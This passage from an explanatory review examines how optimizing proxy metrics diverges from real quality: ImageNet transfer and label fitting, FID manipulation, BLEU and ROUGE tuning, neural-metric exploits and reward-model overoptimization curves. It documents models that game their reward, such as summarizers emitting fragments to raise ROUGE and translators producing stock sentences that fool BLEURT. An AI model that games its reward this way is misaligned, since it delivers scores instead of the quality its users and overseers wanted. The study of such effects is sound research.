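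The usual explanation of ImageNet's success is the shared-cause case, G ← X → M. Here X is the quality of a network's features, the numbers in its inner layers that encode the edges, textures and shapes in an image. Better features raise ImageNet accuracy (M) and make the network more useful for other tasks (G), such as telling bird species apart. As long as researchers raise the score by improving features, usefulness rises with it. If something else raises the score, usefulness does not rise with it, and researchers can't tell the difference from the score alone.

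### Features that transfer and settings that spoil them

Engineers who need a classifier for a new task often start from a network trained on ImageNet. Some keep its features fixed and train only a simple classifier on top. Others fine-tune it, meaning they continue training the whole network on the new task.

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6 to 80.8 percent, on 12 other datasets, including foods, aircraft, pets and textures. It averaged each network's results as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is accuracy, so a gain from 98 to 99 percent counts for more than a gain from 50 to 51. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with this average when the networks' features were kept fixed and 0.96 after fine-tuning. The correlation was only 0.55 for networks trained from scratch on the new task,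 mostly because results on the smaller datasets were erratic.

The figure of 0.99 depended on how the networks learned ImageNet. Kornblith and colleagues had trained all 16 themselves with the same settings. When they instead used versions that other developers had released, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant. They traced the difference to four choices in the training recipe for Inception, a family of networks from Google, which developers of other networks had copied:

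- label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct label;
- dropout, which switches off random units during training;
- an extra classifier attached to a middle layer;
- the omission of a scaling parameter from the layers that normalize the network's internal signals.

These training choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. But when fixed features were used on the other datasets, the gap between the usual Inception recipe and the best recipe was about as large as the gap between the worst and best of the 16 networks. A laboratory that chose its recipe by ImageNet score could therefore gain a fraction of a point on ImageNet while losing years of progress in transfer to other datasets.

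Fine-tuning repaired most of the damage. The recipe may have been a small real improvement for someone who only wanted to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so whether a gain in score is a Goodhart failure depends on the goal the score is meant to measure.

### Tasks that did not come from the web

All 12 of those datasets consisted of images collected from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) chose six datasets that experts had assembled for a practical purpose, and fine-tuned 19 networks on each. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57 percent, for AlexNet, to 83 percent. Accuracy on the new tasks rose with ImageNet accuracy over the full range, but much of that trend came from the weakest networks. The table gives the results for networks above 70 percent on ImageNet, with every task scored from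 0 to 100.

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Task points per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

On four of the six tasks, ten more points on ImageNet went with a gain of half a point or less on the task itself. A gain this small can mean that the task is too easy, which is probably true of the satellite images, where every network above 60 percent on ImageNet scored over 98.5 percent. But the eye-disease task left room for improvement. Varying the colours and geometry of the training images added about 0.03 to the contest's agreement score, which has a maximum of 1. With this and other changes, including extra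 data, ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, reached 0.890. The winning contest entry scored 0.936.

Fang and colleagues checked whether other differences between their tasks and the earlier ones explained the result. The number of categories didn't, since CIFAR-10 has only ten and still showed a strong correlation in their set-up. Neither did the amount of training data or the size of the networks. They suspect that the source of the images matters most. A large enough network trained on enough web photographs will do well on other web photographs, but microscope slides and retinal photographs are unlike most images online.

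On five of the six practical tasks, a network's average accuracy on the other tasks helped to predict its accuracy, beyond what ImageNet accuracy could predict. So there seems to be a general skill at such tasks that ImageNet accuracy stopped tracking. This happened somewhere after VGG, the 2014 design, but the point can't be placed more exactly because the researchers chose the 70 percent cutoff. Kornblith and colleagues found that the later gains carried over to other web datasets, so they were real but useful for fewer purposes than the earlier ones.

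### Learning the quirks of the labels

Some of the gains came from the labels. Each label began as a search term, so a photograph of several objects is labeled with whichever term returned it.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, asked people to name every object in 10,000 of the test photographs and pick out the main one. They found more than one ImageNet object in 2,156 photographs, and in 650 of those, most people chose a main object other than the one on the label. Networks still predicted the label on these photographs much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. For example, a "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often appears with a more prominent military uniform. The networks had probably learned that ImageNet photographs showing both are usually labelled "pickelhaube", which raises the score but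 is little use outside ImageNet.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* offers a way to detect such learning. The researchers asked five people about each doubtful image and accepted every label the answers supported. They call accuracy on the new labels ReaL accuracy. They also compared networks with an "unbiased oracle" that knows all the correct labels for an image and picks one at random. If the original label were also a random choice among the correct ones, no classifier could beat the oracle on average. For the category "desktop computer", whose photographs usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, the oracle would match the original label 29.9 percent of the time. Two of the best networks matched it 71.1 percent of the time. VGG, an older network, matched it 60.0 percent of the time, so networks had been exploiting biases in the labels for years. Across 253 ambiguous categories,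 though, only the recent top networks beat the oracle overall.

The new labels also give a rough measure of how much progress came from this. Each additional point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of the networks in the study, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Based on the accuracies listed in the study, the two halves divide at about 77 to 79 percent on the original labels. The researchers split the networks by rank and did not search for a breakpoint, so the change may have been gradual. Three landmark networks show the same pattern.

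| Step | Gain on original labels (points) | Gain on new labels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 (56.4 to 76.1 percent) | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| ResNet-50 to Noisy Student (76.1 to 88.4 percent) | 12.3 | 7.6 |

By these figures, between a third and a half of the later gain disappears when accuracy is measured with better labels. Label fitting explains only part of that loss, because gains also shrink as accuracy approaches its ceiling, and accuracy was closer to the ceiling on the new labels. But the ceiling can't explain all of it either. In the first step, the odds of a correct answer rose 2.5-fold on the original labels and 2.9-fold on the new ones. In the second, they rose 2.4-fold on the original labels but only 2.0-fold on the new ones.

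*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) disagrees with the Google study less than it seems to. Three of the researchers spent three months judging 182,597 distinct predictions by 72 networks, and found that accuracy on the original labels correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on their own. But the networks date from 2012 to 2018, before Noisy Student and most of the others at the top of the Google study. A near-perfect correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy on the new labels rises with each gain on the original ones. In the Google study, the stronger networks also fell close to a straight line, but a flatter one.

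The networks were still getting better at recognizing images. Human raters in the Google study found fewer clear mistakes in the predictions of more accurate networks. By 2020 the best networks matched the new labels 90.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than the original labels used to score them, which matched 90.0 percent of the time. Tsipras and colleagues found that people accepted the best networks' predictions almost as often as the ImageNet labels. They concluded that ordinary annotators may no longer be able to tell further progress from fitting the dataset.

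Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) have since relabelled all 50,000 images with seven trained annotators in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They judge about 12 percent of the original labels to be wrong, including 3.8 percent on photographs that contain no object from the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs show objects from several categories.

Their results make it possible to estimate how often a network repeats a wrong label. Excluding photographs with no valid object leaves 48,114 images, and the original label is wrong on 4,150 of them. EVA-02, the most accurate network they tested, matched the original label on 91.33 percent of the 48,114, or about 43,940. It gave a valid answer on about 42,570 of the correctly labelled images, so at most that many of its matches came from them. The rest must have come from repeating the wrong label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 mislabelled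 images, or about a third. Some of those may be errors in the new labels, since the annotators were not experts on animal species, but a network that learned from similarly mislabelled training images would behave this way.

The corrected labels raised scores more for some kinds of model than for others. General-purpose language models that accept images gained 5 to 6 points, while networks trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2. SigLIP2-g, which learned from captioned images, trailed the conventional classifier EffNetV2 by 0.3 points on the original labels but led it by 0.8 on the new ones. The annotators saw suggestions from models of several kinds, which may have shifted some labels towards those models' answers. The conventional classifiers kept their order, but EVA-02's lead over EffNetV2 shrank from 4.3 points to 3.1.

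### Accuracy on shifted data

The best evidence that ImageNet gains reflected better recognition comes from tests on images from a different source than the training images, known as distribution shift. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues compared the accuracy of a wide range of models on familiar and shifted data. The two accuracies were strongly correlated for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and for satellite images and wildlife photographs from new places. The correlation held across network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training, as would be expected if both accuracies had a shared cause. It was much weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for tumour detection in tissue slides from a new hospital.

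Fang and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of their own main finding, and they attribute the difference to the type of test. Under distribution shift, the categories stay the same and nobody retrains the network. Their transfer tests use new categories, and fine-tuning gives even a mediocre network a chance to learn what the task requires. An advantage on ImageNet can therefore matter a great deal under distribution shift and very little in transfer.

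Even where the correlation holds, it can hide a weakness that all the networks share. With corrected labels, the networks that Shankar and colleagues examined were 5 to 8 points less accurate on the replicated ImageNet test set than on the original. The accuracy of five trained people differed by less than one point between the two sets. Even a network trained on a billion Instagram photographs lost 5.9 points. Over ten years, networks had become more accurate on both sets, but the gap between the two had narrowed little.

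Some researchers tried to make networks more robust by testing them on photographs with added noise or simulated fog. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to such artificial changes often gave little or no robustness to natural ones. Robustness to artificial changes was itself a proxy, and developers could improve it without gaining much of the robustness they wanted.

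### Fréchet Inception Distance

Image generators have no correct answers to count, so researchers usually rate them by Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Martin Heusel and colleagues proposed in 2017. FID compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. An Inception network that has learned ImageNet converts each image into 2,048 features. The calculation then treats each set of features as a normal distribution, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and measures the distance between the two distributions:

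FID = |μᵣ − μ_g|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^(1/2))

The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and the calculation does not score individual images. The first term is large if generated images differ from real ones on average, and the second is large if the two sets vary in different ways.

A better generator lowers FID because more realistic and varied images produce more realistic and varied features. This made FID a useful guide while generators were improving quickly. But the features come from a network trained to tell ImageNet's categories apart, so the score is also sensitive to whatever matters for that task.

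In 2023 Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues substantially improved a fixed generator's FID without making its pictures look any better. They selected images from its output so that an ImageNet classifier assigned the categories in the same proportions as it did for real photographs. The effect is especially odd for portraits, because ImageNet has almost no categories for people. The classifier has to sort portraits by other things in the picture, such as clothing, so a generator can improve its FID by matching the mix of those things in real portraits.

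The same distortion can arise by accident. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe a generator, FastGAN, that was trained using a network pretrained on ImageNet. Its FID was comparable to that of another generator, StyleGAN2, but human judges rated its images as worse. The training method and the metric relied on similar features, so training improved the features that the metric measures.

FID can also change without any change in the images. Liao, Taori and colleagues report in *Are We Learning Yet?* that common software libraries shrink images differently before passing them to the network, so the same generator gets different scores. In 2020 Alexander Mathiasen and Frederik Hvilshøj made FID fast enough to compute during training, and adding it to the training objective improved the generators' FID. After such training, a lower FID is weak evidence of better pictures, because training may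 have lowered the score in some other way, including the one that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found.

### Telling the two kinds of gain apart

To find out where a gain came from, a researcher can change the parts of the metric that should not matter. For image classifiers, they can correct the labels, and for generators, they can compute the distance with features from a different network. A gain from better quality should mostly remain, so if most of it disappears, it probably came from the part that changed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* calls this kind of stability external validity and requires it for any claim that a higher ImageNet score means progress in image classification.

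Liao and colleagues describe a set of training tricks that raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by four points in 2018, putting it ahead of newer designs that were supposedly better. Anyone who compared an old design trained without these tricks to a new design trained with them would have credited the new design with gains that came from the training. Training both designs the same way separates the two effects. Repeating the comparison on another task, as Kornblith and colleagues did, shows whether either gain helps there too.

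A gain may fail to transfer because the second task has no room left for improvement. To rule this out, the researcher needs a well-tuned result to compare with, like the winning contest entries that Fang and colleagues used. A score can also be too high to come from recognition alone. The unbiased oracle sets that limit, and a classifier that exceeds it must be using something else. This check needs no second task, but people must list all the correct answers for each image.

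All of these checks are weaker when the second measurement repeats the errors of the first. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 images in the replicated test set are mislabeled. They estimate at least 2,861 out of 50,889 for ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings that many researchers use to test robustness. Both estimates assume that when two models agree on an answer, they are wrong about as often on these datasets as on ImageNet. If that assumption holds, part of the agreement between ImageNet and its successors may come from shared mistakes.

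## Translation and summarization systems trained on the metric

Most of the score gains described so far came from people who built a system and then scored it. Since 2003, translation researchers have also optimized systems directly for the score, and summarization researchers later did the same. In several of these experiments people then rated the output, and their ratings show how training on a weak metric affected quality.

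### Tuning a dozen weights to raise BLEU

A phrase-based translation system considers a huge number of candidate translations for each sentence and outputs the one with the highest total

score(e) = w₁h₁(e) + w₂h₂(e) + … + w_M h_M(e)

Each h is a feature, a number that describes one aspect of the candidate e. One feature reflects how often human translators used the candidate's phrases to translate those in the source, another reflects how probable the wording is in the target language, and a third counts the candidate's words. The weights w set the balance between the features.

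Neubig and Watanabe (2016), in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, explain that developers estimate the features from hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of translated sentences, without using BLEU, and then choose the weights on a separate development set of about a thousand sentences. The system memorises long phrases from the larger collection, so weights chosen on the same text would rely on phrases that new sentences don't contain.

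Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced what became the usual way to choose the weights. The method, known as MERT, has four steps:

1. Translate the development set with the current weights and keep a list of the highest-scoring candidates for each sentence.
2. Merge these lists with the lists from earlier rounds.
3. Find the weights that would pick, from the merged lists, the set of translations with the highest BLEU score.
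4. Return to step 1 with the new weights, and stop when no new candidates appear.

Step 3 is difficult because a tiny change to a weight usually changes no translations, so BLEU has no slope for the search to follow. MERT avoids this problem by changing one weight at a time. If that weight moves by γ, each candidate's total follows the straight line a + γb. Suppose three candidates for a sentence have totals of 2 − γ, 1 and −1 + γ. The system picks the first when γ is below 1, the second when γ is between 1 and 2, and the third when γ is above 2. MERT collects these crossing points for all the sentences, computes BLEU once for each interval between them, and moves the weight into the interval with the best score. It repeats this for other weights and from many random starting points, because the search easily gets stuck.

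Minimum error rate training (MERT) has little room to exploit BLEU's weaknesses when it optimizes for that metric. BLEU often gives a translation and a shuffled version of it the same score, but a system would have to find a suitable shuffle for each sentence to exploit this. MERT uses the same weights for all sentences, and they only change the balance between features that developers chose because they track accuracy and fluency.

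Even so, a few weights can do damage if one of them controls something that the search misjudges. Neubig and Watanabe describe what happens when all the candidates in the lists are too short. Tuning then pushes the weights towards long translations, far past the best setting, because the lists contain no overlong candidates to score badly. This is extremal Goodhart on a small scale, and step 2 corrects it. The next round produces overlong translations, which join the lists and score badly, so the weights move back.

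Translation improved while MERT was in wide use. Neubig and Watanabe found that 80 percent of the systems at WMT used it in 2011 and 63 percent in 2014. Over those years, human judges came to prefer statistical systems to rule-based ones. Developers preferred MERT for tuning up to about 20 features and other algorithms for a few hundred. Nobody had a widely proven method for tuning millions.

### Whether a better metric makes a better target

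In 2006, Callison-Burch and colleagues asked whether tuning a system to BLEU guarantees better translations. Och had assumed that "improved evaluation measures lead directly to improved machine translation quality". If so, a metric that agreed better with human judgments should also be a better target for tuning. *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (Cer, Manning and Jurafsky, 2010) tested this assumption.

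They took an Arabic–English system with 16 weights and a Chinese–English system with 14, and used MERT to tune each to one metric after another. Apart from the weights, each system stayed the same. The metrics included BLEU and three that earlier studies had found to agree better with human judgement:

- TERp, an extension of the edit-counting metric TER that accepts synonyms and paraphrases;
- TERpA, a version of TERp with edit costs fitted to human judgements;
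- METEOR, which pairs up matching words and synonyms, and has a "ranking" version fitted to human rankings from WMT.

Online workers then compared the output of two tunings on 200 sentences, with three votes for each sentence. The table shows some of the results, with the preferred target first. The last column gives the probability of a share at least that high if people had no preference.

| Source language | Preferred target | Other target | Sentences on which people preferred it | Probability by chance |
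|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | BLEU | METEOR, ranking | 62.0% | below 0.001 |
| Arabic | BLEU | METEOR, standard | 54.5% | 0.11 |
| Arabic | TERp | BLEU | 51.0% | 0.42 |
| Chinese | BLEU | TERp | 57.5% | 0.02 |
| Chinese | BLEU | TERpA | 54.5% | 0.11 |
| Chinese | METEOR, standard | BLEU | 52.5% | 0.26 |

The metrics that agreed best with people were not the best ones to tune systems to. Tuning to TERpA, which had been fitted to human judgements, worked no better than tuning to TERp. For Arabic, tuning to the ranking version of METEOR, which had been fitted to human preferences, worked clearly worse than tuning to BLEU.

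The evidence that BLEU was better than TERp is weaker. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 57.5 to 42.5 would appear in about one comparison in 25, and Cer and colleagues reported 25 comparisons, so chance could have produced this one. The result also did not recur in Arabic. The Arabic result for METEOR is too strong to explain by chance in this way.

Length is a likely reason for METEOR's trouble. Its usual settings reward a translation for covering the words of the reference much more than they penalize it for adding others, so they favour long translations. The Chinese–English system tuned to standard METEOR needed 85 edits per 100 reference words, against 77 for the one tuned to BLEU. When Cer and colleagues gave equal weight to covering the reference and avoiding extra words, the figure for METEOR fell to 75. The earlier studies had compared finished systems.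 MERT had probably kept most of those to a reasonable length by tuning them to BLEU, which penalizes both short translations and extra words. METEOR's leniency toward extra words therefore hardly mattered until the search could raise the METEOR score by making translations longer.

Tuning the Chinese–English system to TERp five times from different random starting points produced BLEU scores with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 0.3 for tuning to BLEU. A target that gives such erratic results is risky even if it ranks finished systems well.

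Standard BLEU counts sequences of up to four words. On new Chinese sentences, the system tuned to a version that counts only up to three scored 0.7 points higher on standard BLEU than the system tuned to standard BLEU itself. Systems tuned to versions that count sequences longer than four words scored higher on the development set, but this advantage vanished on new text. Tuning evidently overfitted, though with 14 weights the loss was under a point.

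Neubig and Watanabe cite a second large comparison, from 2011, that also favoured BLEU as a target, along with later reports in which newer metrics did better. They conclude that few results showed consistent gains in human ratings from optimizing any metric other than BLEU.

### Reinforcement learning on a sentence score

Developers first train a neural translation system by adjusting its many millions of weights to make human translations more probable, word by word. Some then continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards the system for how well each whole output scores on the metric.

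*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a typical procedure. For each source sentence X, the system draws 15 translations at random according to its own probabilities. A program scores each translation Y against the reference, giving a reward r(Y), and subtracts the average reward of the 15, r̄. Training then moves the weights in the direction

(r(Y) − r̄) × ∇ log P(Y | X)

where ∇ log P(Y | X) is the direction that makes Y more probable. Translations that scored above average become more likely, and those below average become less likely.

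BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so the Google team used a substitute called GLEU. It is the number of matching n-grams of one to four words, divided by the total number of such n-grams in the output or in the reference, whichever is larger. The table shows GLEU for the three translations used earlier to explain BLEU, as if they were the only ones the system had sampled. The reference is "the committee postponed the vote until next week".

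| Translation | Share of output matched | Share of reference matched | GLEU | GLEU minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the panel put off the vote to the following week | 5/34 | 5/26 | 0.15 | −0.33 |
| the committee postponed the vote until last week | 19/26 | 19/26 | 0.73 | +0.26 |
| the committee postponed the vote | 14/14 | 14/26 | 0.54 | +0.07 |

Training on this sentence would make the wrong date more likely and the correct paraphrase less likely. One such step does little harm, but the metric penalizes paraphrase in many sentences.

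The Google team limited how far training on the metric could go. They began reinforcement learning only after ordinary training had stopped improving the system, kept the ordinary objective with a small weight, and stopped when BLEU on a development set no longer rose. They then combined eight such systems for English–French, and people fluent in both languages rated 500 translations from 0 to 6.

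| English–French system | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

Switching from phrase-based to neural translation raised the rating by about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, the further 0.81 points from reinforcement learning should have added about 0.14, but the rating fell by 0.02. The team suggested that 500 sentences might be too few, that the gain might be too small for people to notice, or that BLEU no longer tracked translation quality.

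Reinforcement learning raised the system's BLEU score on the English–French development set from 30.3 to 32.0. Tuning two settings, which control the length of translations and how fully they cover the source, raised the original system to 31.4 and the one refined with reinforcement learning to 32.2. This tuning cut the gain from reinforcement learning by about half, from 1.7 points to 0.8. On English–German, reinforcement learning added about 0.4 points on the development set and nothing on the test set.

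Because of these doubts, the team left reinforcement learning out of the systems it trained on Google's own, much larger datasets. Those systems made far fewer errors than phrase-based ones in the 2016 ratings. This large improvement in quality therefore came without direct optimization of the score.

### Summaries that scored well and read badly

Reinforcement learning did more harm in summarization. The usual metric for summaries is ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a program's summary and one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE is at least as crude as BLEU. On a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, copying an article's first three sentences gives a ROUGE-1 score of 39.2, higher than many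 neural systems achieved in 2017.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained one network on such articles in three ways. The first version learned only to predict the words of human summaries. The other two started from its weights and continued training, one with reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L alone and the other with a mixture of ROUGE-L and word prediction. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article.

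| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the worst summaries. One of them, about a Formula One race, starts with two good sentences and then breaks up into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." and "And." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the summary of the same article from the version trained on word prediction scored 41.6 and read much better. Fragments can raise the score because ROUGE gives credit for each extra matching word, whether or not the sentence is complete.

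Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, and the summaries failed in a different way. They almost always ran to the maximum length, and many broke off mid-sentence.

The mixture produced summaries that people rated slightly above those from word prediction alone, and it kept a little over half of the gain in ROUGE-1. The evaluation covered 100 articles and reported no margin of error, so the improvement of about 0.3 in each rating could be partly luck, but the recovery in readability from 4.18 to 7.04 is too large for that. Readable summaries weren't always accurate. The mixture's summary of the race article called the driver Jenson Button a "team mate", which the article did not say. The raters scored readability and relevance, neither of which measures accuracy directly.

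Another way to limit the damage is to let the reward influence fewer decisions. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) uses reinforcement learning to choose which sentences of an article to summarise, and a separately trained network rewrites them. ROUGE can then affect what the summary covers much more than how it is worded. People compared 100 of the resulting summaries with those of a strong system from 2017 and preferred the new ones for both relevance and readability. The paper omits the scores of the model that Paulus and colleagues had trained on ROUGE alone, because that model's summaries were hard to read.

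### Choosing and training translations with neural metrics

ROUGE and BLEU count matching words, so researchers hoped metrics that compare meanings would be safer targets. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google used BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, to choose among translations that a system had already produced.

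Translation systems normally output a sentence to which they give a high probability. They find it by beam search, which builds the sentence word by word and keeps only the few most probable beginnings at each step. Freitag's team instead drew many translations of each sentence and picked the one that agreed best with the rest according to a metric u:

chosen translation = the h with the highest average of u(h, r) over the other samples r

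Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the metric to compare each sampled translation with the other samples instead of a human reference. It involves no training, and the metric only chooses among sentences to which the translation system gave a reasonably high probability.

Professional translators marked clearly fewer errors in the translations selected using BLEURT than in those from beam search, and the difference was statistically significant for English–German. The BLEURT-selected translations scored lower on BLEU, so a team that relied on BLEU would have rejected the improvement.

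The comparison between metrics resembles the results from 2010. A neural metric from the YiSi family tracked human ratings better than BLEU at WMT in 2019, but a metric from the same family did worse than BLEU at choosing translations. For at least one language pair, the translations chosen with YiSi ranked below those from beam search, while those chosen with sentence-level BLEU ranked above them. BLEURT did better than both YiSi and BLEU.

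In 2023 Yiming Yan and colleagues trained translation systems to score higher on neural metrics, using minimum risk training, which, like Google's procedure, shifts probability towards translations with better scores. Training on BLEURT led systems to produce stock sentences that BLEURT rated highly regardless of the source text. Yan and colleagues call these "universal adversarial translations" and also found them for BARTScore, another neural metric. They traced the weakness partly to biases in the metrics' training data. When they added word-level constraints, the metrics became harder to exploit and the translation systems improved.

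BLEU doesn't have this failure because it counts matches with the reference for one particular sentence, so a stock sentence can't score well on every input. A neural metric evaluates ordinary translations more accurately, but nobody has tested it on most of the strange outputs that training can produce. Word-level constraints may have helped because word matching and neural metrics tend to fail on different outputs.

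In 2025 Zhaopeng Feng and colleagues combined the two kinds of metric. They trained language models to translate by reinforcement learning, with a reward that mixed BLEU and COMETKiwi, a version of the learned metric COMET that needs no reference. They reported strong results on automatic metrics. Such results need care because, as José Pombal and colleagues found the same year, when developers use a metric to filter training data or choose outputs, its scores for individual translations become strongly distorted. The distortion also affected related metrics that the developers had not used, so training on one neural metric and testing on another is not a reliable check.

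### Free parameters, metrics and starting points

These experiments differ in many ways at once, but a few comparisons hold most things fixed.

| Comparison | What differed | What people found |
|---|---|---|
| One phrase-based system tuned to several metrics | the metric | mostly similar quality, with a few clear losses |
| One summarizer trained on ROUGE-L, with and without word prediction | a term that holds the system near its starting point | readability of 7.04 with it and 4.18 without |
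| English–French systems before and after reinforcement learning | optimization of GLEU | no visible difference |

The number of free parameters limits which flaws in a metric a system can exploit. With 14 or 16 weights, tuning to a poorly chosen metric usually did little harm, and the worst result in the table from 2010 was a 62 to 38 split in people's preferences. The summarizer had at least 15 million weights in its table of input words alone, enough to learn to write fragments that no setting of a phrase-based system would produce so consistently. Google's system was larger still, though, and its quality did not visibly suffer, so a large network is not harmful by itself.

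Starting from a good model was not enough either. Both summarizers trained on ROUGE-L began from the same competent version, but only the one that kept word prediction in its objective throughout stayed fluent. Google's team also kept word prediction in the objective, and stopped training early. Choosing among existing outputs, as Freitag and colleagues did, limits optimization more strictly because it leaves the translation system unchanged. The stock sentences that Yan and colleagues found would rarely be among the candidates.

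The quality of the metric mattered most in that restricted setting, where choosing with BLEURT gave better results than choosing with BLEU. When a system was trained on the metric, it was more useful to know how badly the metric could fail on any output the system could produce. Correlation with human ratings of existing systems doesn't show this, because those systems seldom produce the outputs on which the metric fails badly. None of these studies varied the metric, the number of free parameters and the strength of the restraint together, so they can't show how much each contributed.

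## Selection and gradient optimization compared

Paulus and colleagues rated the summaries of a model that had finished training on ROUGE-L, so their results show that quality fell but not when it began to fall. To find that point, researchers have to measure quality repeatedly as optimization increases. They also have to measure the amount of optimization, usually with the KL divergence.

### KL divergence and best-of-n sampling

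The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If a language model gave the answer x a probability of Q(x) before optimization and gives it P(x) afterwards, then

KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is in nats, or in bits if the logarithm has base 2, and one nat equals 1.44 bits. An unchanged model has a KL divergence of zero. A model that now gives only answers from what used to be its top thousandth has moved by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

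Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize a proxy. The model writes n answers to a question, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If a share u of the model's answers score lower than a given answer, best-of-n makes that answer n × u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. It is less than 6.9 because the best of 1,000 answers does not always come from the top thousandth.

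| n | KL in nats | KL in bits | d = √KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 3.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 18.5 | 3.58 |

The last column is useful because gains tend to grow with d. If scores are normally distributed, moving a model by K nats can raise its average score by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Best-of-4 moves a model a third as far in d as best-of-1,000 does. In a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, OpenAI reports that best-of-4 significantly increased human preference for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a web browser. Going further takes many more samples, about 2.7 times as many for each extra nat.

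### A gold model in place of human raters

Tracing a full curve takes more quality ratings than people can affordably provide. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. Their experiment had five steps:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences for its InstructGPT project, and called it the gold model.
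2. They had a language model write pairs of answers to the same prompts, and had the gold model mark the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.
4. They optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
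5. They scored the optimized answers with the gold model.

The scores were shifted so that the model's average was 0 before optimization, and the gold scores were scaled to a variance of 1. Because the gold score is correct by definition, the experiment leaves out the ways human labels differ from what people want, for example when raters choose an answer that only looks right.

### The shape of the curves

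As optimization increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score R:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α determines the early gains and β determines how quickly they fade. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small amounts of optimization, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the value of d at which its curve turns.

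| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / (4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain has gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. It would return to its starting value at 25 nats, but that would take about 200 billion samples for every question. In practice, best-of-n can lose part of its gain but would rarely lose all of it, unless the proxy is bad enough for the peak to come early.

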